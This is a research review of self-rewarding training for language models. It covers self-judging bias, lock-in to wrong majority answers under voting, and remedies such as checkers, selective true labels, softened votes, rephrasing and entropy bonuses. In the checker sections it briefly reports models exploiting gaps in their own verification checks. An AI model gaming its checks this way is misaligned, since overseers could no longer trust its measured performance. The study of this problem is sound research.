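Tasks with answer keys make it easier to test whether a judge unfairly favours its own answers. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a rival's right one has made an error, and researchers can compare how often other judges of similar accuracy make the same error. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) cites large experiments by Chen and others on such tasks, including mathematics. The paper itself studies open-ended tasks, where quality is harder to establish and self-rewarding is most useful.

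### Frozen and retrained judges

In the standard procedure, the same model writes and judges the answers, so the judge changes whenever the writer does. The alternative is to use a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge throughout. Its familiarity bonus then depends only on the starting model's probabilities, so each answer's score stays fixed.

In the simple model, the same answer wins whether the judge is frozen or retrained. With a frozen judge, the inferior answer's log-odds change by (cL₀ − d)/β in every round, where L₀ is their starting value. A retrained judge produces the same change in the first round and a larger one in the same direction in each later round. The table continues the earlier example, with d = 0.2, c = 0.5 and β = 1.

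| Inferior answer's share at the start | After five rounds, no familiarity bonus | After five rounds, frozen judge | After five rounds, retrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 46% | 88% | 98% |
| 55% | 31% | 43% | 25% |

Retraining the judge speeds the rise of whichever answer is already winning, even if it is the better one. The main advantage of a frozen judge is that its scores don't change when an answer becomes more common by accident. If chance, or training on other questions, pushes an inferior answer from 55% to 65%, a retrained judge will start to favour it and a frozen one will not. But a frozen judge can't improve, and it may be poor at grading answers unlike any the starting model would write.

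Experiments have not yet separated these effects. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* replaced the self-judge with Auto-J, a fixed outside judge. The 6-billion-parameter version of Auto-J gave about the same results as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version gave better ones. This suggests that the judge's quality matters more than whether it changes, but Auto-J also differs from the self-judge in size and training.

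*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports the opposite result. After one round, a fixed 34-billion-parameter reward model gave a win rate of 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for self-judging. The researchers suspect that the reward model favoured long answers. One round is also too short to test the effect of freezing the judge, because the self-judge has not yet changed either.

The largest difference appears in the *CREAM* experiments, where Llama-2's accuracy after two rounds was 59.4% with a fixed outside reward model and 40.1% with its own scores. But the outside model's scoring also used labels from the tests' training sets, so the comparison mostly shows the value of outside information.

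A direct test would start two runs from the same model and freeze the judge in only one, much as Shafayat and colleagues fixed the labels in advance for majority voting. The test should also track the judge's accuracy separately from the writer's, as Yang and colleagues recommend for self-improving systems in general.

That check should include the model's latest answers. In the meta-rewarding experiment, the judge's agreement with human rankings of human-written answers rose at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds. The researchers think this probably happened because the judge was training on the model's own answers, which had become less like the human-written ones.

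## Ways to prevent lock-in and how well they work

Take a question with two possible answers, and let x be the share of the correct one. Under replicator dynamics, x changes at the rate

x(1 − x) × D(x),

where D(x) is the correct answer's average score minus the wrong answer's. With a majority vote, D(x) is negative whenever x is below one half, and it approaches −1 as the correct answer becomes rare. The wrong answer stops being an attracting state only if D(x) is positive even when x is close to zero. Few remedies achieve that. Most of them shrink D(x), add a term that keeps rare answers alive, or shorten the steps, so they move the threshold or delay lock-in.

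### Checking answers instead of counting them

If the model trains directly on a checker's verdicts, D(x) equals Youden's index at every share, and any positive value removes the wrong attracting state. Many tasks allow such checks because verifying an answer is easier than finding it. In an integration example from He and colleagues, a program can test a proposed antiderivative numerically at a few points. Test suites can similarly check programs, and proof checkers can check formal proofs. However, a check covers only what its designers specified, so a model can still exploit the gaps.

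A model can sometimes check its own answers. He et al. trained two small Qwen3 models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression, then answered a second prompt asking whether the expression used the right numbers and hit the target. Both models reached higher accuracy on new puzzles with this self-check reward than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checks, but their accuracy then recovered while the true success rate kept rising.

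In this self-scoring loop, the score depends on arithmetic rather than on how often the model writes an expression. The model must still be able to check answers competently. The untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both, improving from just over 60% to over 80%. Countdown also suits this method because checking an answer takes only a few sums, which makes the model less likely to repeat its own mistake.

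Liao and colleagues used a checker to weight votes instead. A second language model turns each solution into a short Python program, and an answer that matches the program's output gets five votes instead of one. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% under plain voting. Part of this gain came from using an outside checker, since the model reached only 16.7% when it checked its own solutions. The method scored higher in all 15 comparisons across models and benchmarks.

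Weighting votes by a checker's verdicts can lower the share a correct answer needs to win, but the model can still lock in to a wrong answer. Suppose the checker passes half of the correct answers and a fifth of the wrong ones, and an answer gets 5 votes if it passes and 1 if it fails. A correct answer then gets 3 votes on average and a wrong one 1.8, so the correct answer wins a vote over many samples if it makes up more than 37.5% of them. Below that share, the wrong answer wins. Training directly on the same checker's verdicts would favour the correct answer at any share, provided the checker's error rates stayed the same.

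The results suggest that the model locked in to the weighted vote. Without training, a tool-checked vote over 16 samples scored 20.8% on AIME and 51.5% on AMC. After training, single answers scored nearly the same, at 20.8% and 50.9%.

Counting only the answers the checker approved would lower the threshold further, to 29% in this example, but it worked less well in practice. The checker was right only about 73% of the time, and Liao and colleagues explain that a strict filter lets through wrong answers the checker approved and discards correct ones it rejected. The calculation also assumes many votes and the same error rates on every question.

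Checking 64 answers per question used 61% more tokens than plain voting. But voting with 16 checked answers scored 20.0% on AIME, well above plain voting with 64, and used 60% fewer tokens. Checking helped most on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, where a solver could test each solution. On these puzzles, plain voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checked voting raised it to 78.5%.

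### A few true labels

A true label removes the wrong attracting state for only one question, so the choice of which questions to label matters. Wang and colleagues measure a label's value by how much it would change the GRPO advantages of the sampled answers. By this measure, labels are most valuable when a correct answer narrowly loses the majority vote. Suppose five of eight samples give the same wrong answer. If the other three are correct, the true label reverses every advantage, and the distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.7, the largest possible. If only one is correct, the distance is 4.9. If none is, it is 2.8, because the label can stop the model from reinforcing the wrong answer but there is no correct sample to reinforce.

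Calculating this distance requires the label, so their method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict the distance. The first picks out questions whose majority answer looks reliable, and the model trains on those answers. The second chooses which of the remaining questions to label, and CARE drops the rest. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The results in the middle two columns use labels for 20% of the questions.

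| Model | Votes only | Random labels, votes for the rest | CARE | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Labelling randomly chosen questions made almost no difference. CARE did better, but it both chooses which questions to label and drops unreliable votes. Dropping those votes explains part of the gain, since the other selection methods improved when the team trained them on the labelled questions alone. The choice of questions matters too, because CARE did worse when it picked them at random from the unreliable ones.

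These runs lasted two passes through the data, long enough for majority voting to collapse while CARE stayed stable, so they are better evidence than most short comparisons. Apart from the labels it needs, the method adds little overhead, and dropping questions cut the time per step by about 21%.

### Filtering and what it converges to

Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how accurate a filter must be when it selects which of a model's outputs to keep for the next round of training. In their experiments, a perfect filter made synthetic data as good as clean data. Weaker filters generally did worse, and with one of them, performance peaked at an intermediate amount of data.

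Their theory predicts a threshold. When there are two labels, a classifier trained on plenty of filtered data learns whichever label is more common, so it learns the correct one only if most of the examples that pass the filter are correct. For example, if 40% of the examples are correct, and the filter passes 80% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, then correct examples that pass make up 32% of the original data and wrong ones make up 36%, so the classifier learns the wrong label.

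If the filtering is repeated and the generative model reproduces the proportions in its data, the filter only has to pass correct outputs more often than wrong ones, as with a noisy reward. If it passes 80% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones, each round multiplies the odds of a correct output by 80/60. The correct share therefore rises from 40% to 47%, then 54%, and eventually approaches 100%.

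Filtering can itself cause lock-in if the filter accepts some outputs more often than others. After t rounds, an output's share is proportional to its starting share times its acceptance rate to the power t, so the output with the highest acceptance rate eventually takes over, whether or not it is the best. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that, in linear regression, a biased verifier can improve the model at first, but in the long run the model converges to the verifier's biased estimate.

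People who choose their favourite outputs act as a filter of this kind. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) shows that retraining on these choices implicitly optimizes the preference behind them. If users pick from many candidates with probability proportional to e^r, where r is how much they like an output, the expected result is the exponential update. Over many rounds, even a mildly preferred output then becomes almost the only one produced. Mixing in real data limits this effect. For example, if two outputs differ in r by 1 and 10% of each round's data comes from a real source split evenly between them, the preferred output settles at about 92% instead of 100%.

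That result assumes tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets them shift in response to the model and warns of preference drift and diversity collapse. If people come to like what they see most often, the score depends on popularity again and the filter no longer protects against lock-in.

### Softening the vote

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single majority label with several, each weighted by its number of votes. With two answers, if the weights equal the vote shares, the push towards the leader is proportional to the gap between the shares. At a 55:45 split, that is 10% of the full push, compared with about 58% when training on the single majority label from 64 samples. The leader still gains, so the weighting slows lock-in on a wrong answer but doesn't prevent it.

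The method also gives less weight to questions on which the untrained model was unsure. When a question's samples agree too little, the method sets all their rewards to zero and subtracts a constant from every advantage. If the model samples from its current policy, the constant has no effect on average, so the main result is that answers no longer earn a reward for matching a weak majority.

After training on about 14,000 DAPO problems with the new method, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for majority voting and 51.4% for true labels. The new method nearly matched true labels only because of one science benchmark, where it scored 80.9% and true labels scored 73.7%. On the other five, it averaged 44.9%, below the 46.9% for true labels but still far above the 38.7% for majority voting.

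Rephrasing a question can correct a wrong majority answer that depends on the question's wording. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model's answers to each version on the majority answer to the other. In a simplified mathematical model with two possible answers, where each version is treated separately, the correct answer wins if its average log-odds across the two versions are above zero. For example, if the correct answer has a 40% share under one wording and 70% under the other, its log-odds are −0.41 and 0.85, which average 0.22, so it wins under both. An error that is the majority answer to both versions still locks in.

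Zhang and colleagues also tested labels from a slowly updated teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the model's past weights. The teacher averages out brief swings but eventually follows any lasting change, so it only delays lock-in unless its updates almost stop. With Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy on school mathematics was 89.8% with majority voting, 92.4% with the teacher and 93.7% with rephrasing. On AIME 2024, the teacher and rephrasing both scored slightly below majority voting. Neither collapsed during training, as other self-rewarding methods did. Both require generating extra answers, either from the teacher or to the rephrased question.

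*TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model rephrase questions and pools the answers in a joint vote. Qwen3-4B averaged about 62% across four benchmarks with this method, compared with 54% for majority voting. However, the rephrasing prompt includes the current majority answer, which could lead the model to alter a question to fit a wrong answer. The method also trains on more questions, so the gain does not come from the joint vote alone.

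### Catching correct answers before they vanish

Lin and colleagues watch how often a question's majority answer changes, which they call its flip rate. A high flip rate means that the race is still open, and measuring it needs no labels. Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses it in three ways:

- While the winner keeps changing, the method reduces the reward, which amounts to taking smaller steps in a close race.
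- During the same period, it also rewards losing answers that have at least a quarter of the votes.
- Once a contested question has settled, it often skips further updates on that question.

The support for losing answers stops when the flip rate falls, so the model can still settle on a wrong answer. Skipping updates can preserve a correct answer's remaining share but does not restore the share it has lost.

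On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the proportion of problems that got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 29.2%, while each component alone gave 26.8% to 27.6%. A rival method, SCOPE, scored slightly higher on this model, at 29.6%. The gain was only about two points on Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of its problems reliably, so lock-in could do it less harm.

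### Supplying variation

Biologists add mutation to the replicator equation by moving a little probability from every type to all the others:

dp_i/dt = p_i(s_i − s̄) + μ(1/n − p_i).

Mutation works much like a constant inflow from an evenly split source. With two answers and a vote of three, a mutation rate of 0.1 leaves two attracting states, where the answers are split about 95:5 or 5:95. Only a rate above 0.75 removes both states, and the answers then end up evenly split even if the correct one was ahead.

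An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability across answers, behaves similarly near an even split but protects rare answers much less. At a strength of 0.1, the losing answer keeps only about 0.005% of the probability, too little to appear in ordinary samples. Raising the sampling temperature also adds variation. When He and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 1.2 under majority voting, training stayed stable for longer but peak accuracy was lower.

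Novelty rewards are more selective. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025), an answer that matches the majority receives a reward between 0.5 and 1, and a valid answer that does not match receives one between −1 and −0.5. Within each group, solutions whose reasoning differs most from the others score highest. Like the uniformity penalty, this is meant to stop common derivations of the same answer from having an advantage. But the majority answer always scores above its rivals, so training can still push the model toward a wrong answer if the majority is wrong.

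The full method, EVOL-RL, adds an entropy bonus and a looser upper clipping limit, which lets rare rewarded tokens gain more probability in one update. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy with one attempt and with the best of 16 attempts on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data.

| Training method | Trained on MATH-500: one attempt | 16 attempts | Trained on AIME 2024: one attempt | 16 attempts |
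|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 30.0% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote | 7.2% | 29.9% | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 16.1% | 41.9% | 17.1% | 42.0% |
| Without novelty reward | 11.1% | 34.8% | 15.9% | 37.4% |
| Without entropy bonus | 14.7% | 34.3% | 6.6% | 27.8% |
| Without looser clipping | 11.4% | 31.3% | 8.1% | 31.1% |

Every component helped, but their relative importance depended on the training set. In the AIME 2024 runs, removing the entropy bonus alone hurt performance more than removing both it and the looser clipping, which suggests that the components interact or that results vary considerably between runs.

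Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one sample was right on questions where the majority was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105, this fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with majority voting and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. EVOL-RL therefore preserved more correct alternatives, but 105 steps are too few to show that it would do so indefinitely. In the same team's matched comparison, rephrasing beat majority voting on AIME 2024 when the model had one attempt at each problem but not when it had 16, so a more reliable vote does not necessarily preserve variety.

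### Limiting movement

With a KL penalty towards the starting model, the odds of an answer that keeps winning the vote settle at e^(1/β) times their starting value, where β is the penalty's strength. He et al. used β = 0.005, which lets the odds grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰. This helps explain why their penalty barely delayed collapse. The penalty also made training more variable and used extra memory.

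β would have to be about 0.56, more than 100 times as strong, to stop an answer that starts at 60% from passing 90%. That would preserve the alternative answers, but it would limit correct majority answers just as much.

Smaller steps do not change the sign of D(x). They still favour the answer that leads at the start, whether or not it is correct, and they require more updates for the same improvement. The majority-vote studies do not show whether smaller steps do more than delay collapse.

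Early stopping saves compute and keeps the gains made before a decline, but it needs a signal for when to stop. With 200 labelled problems, a measured accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to reveal a collapse but not to locate the peak. Overall accuracy can also give a late warning. In plain majority-vote training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, Lin and colleagues found that 53.8% of problems got worse while average accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. The flip rate needs no labels and fell before accuracy did, so it gives an earlier warning. But it also falls when the model settles on correct answers, and stopping then would give up some of the improvement.
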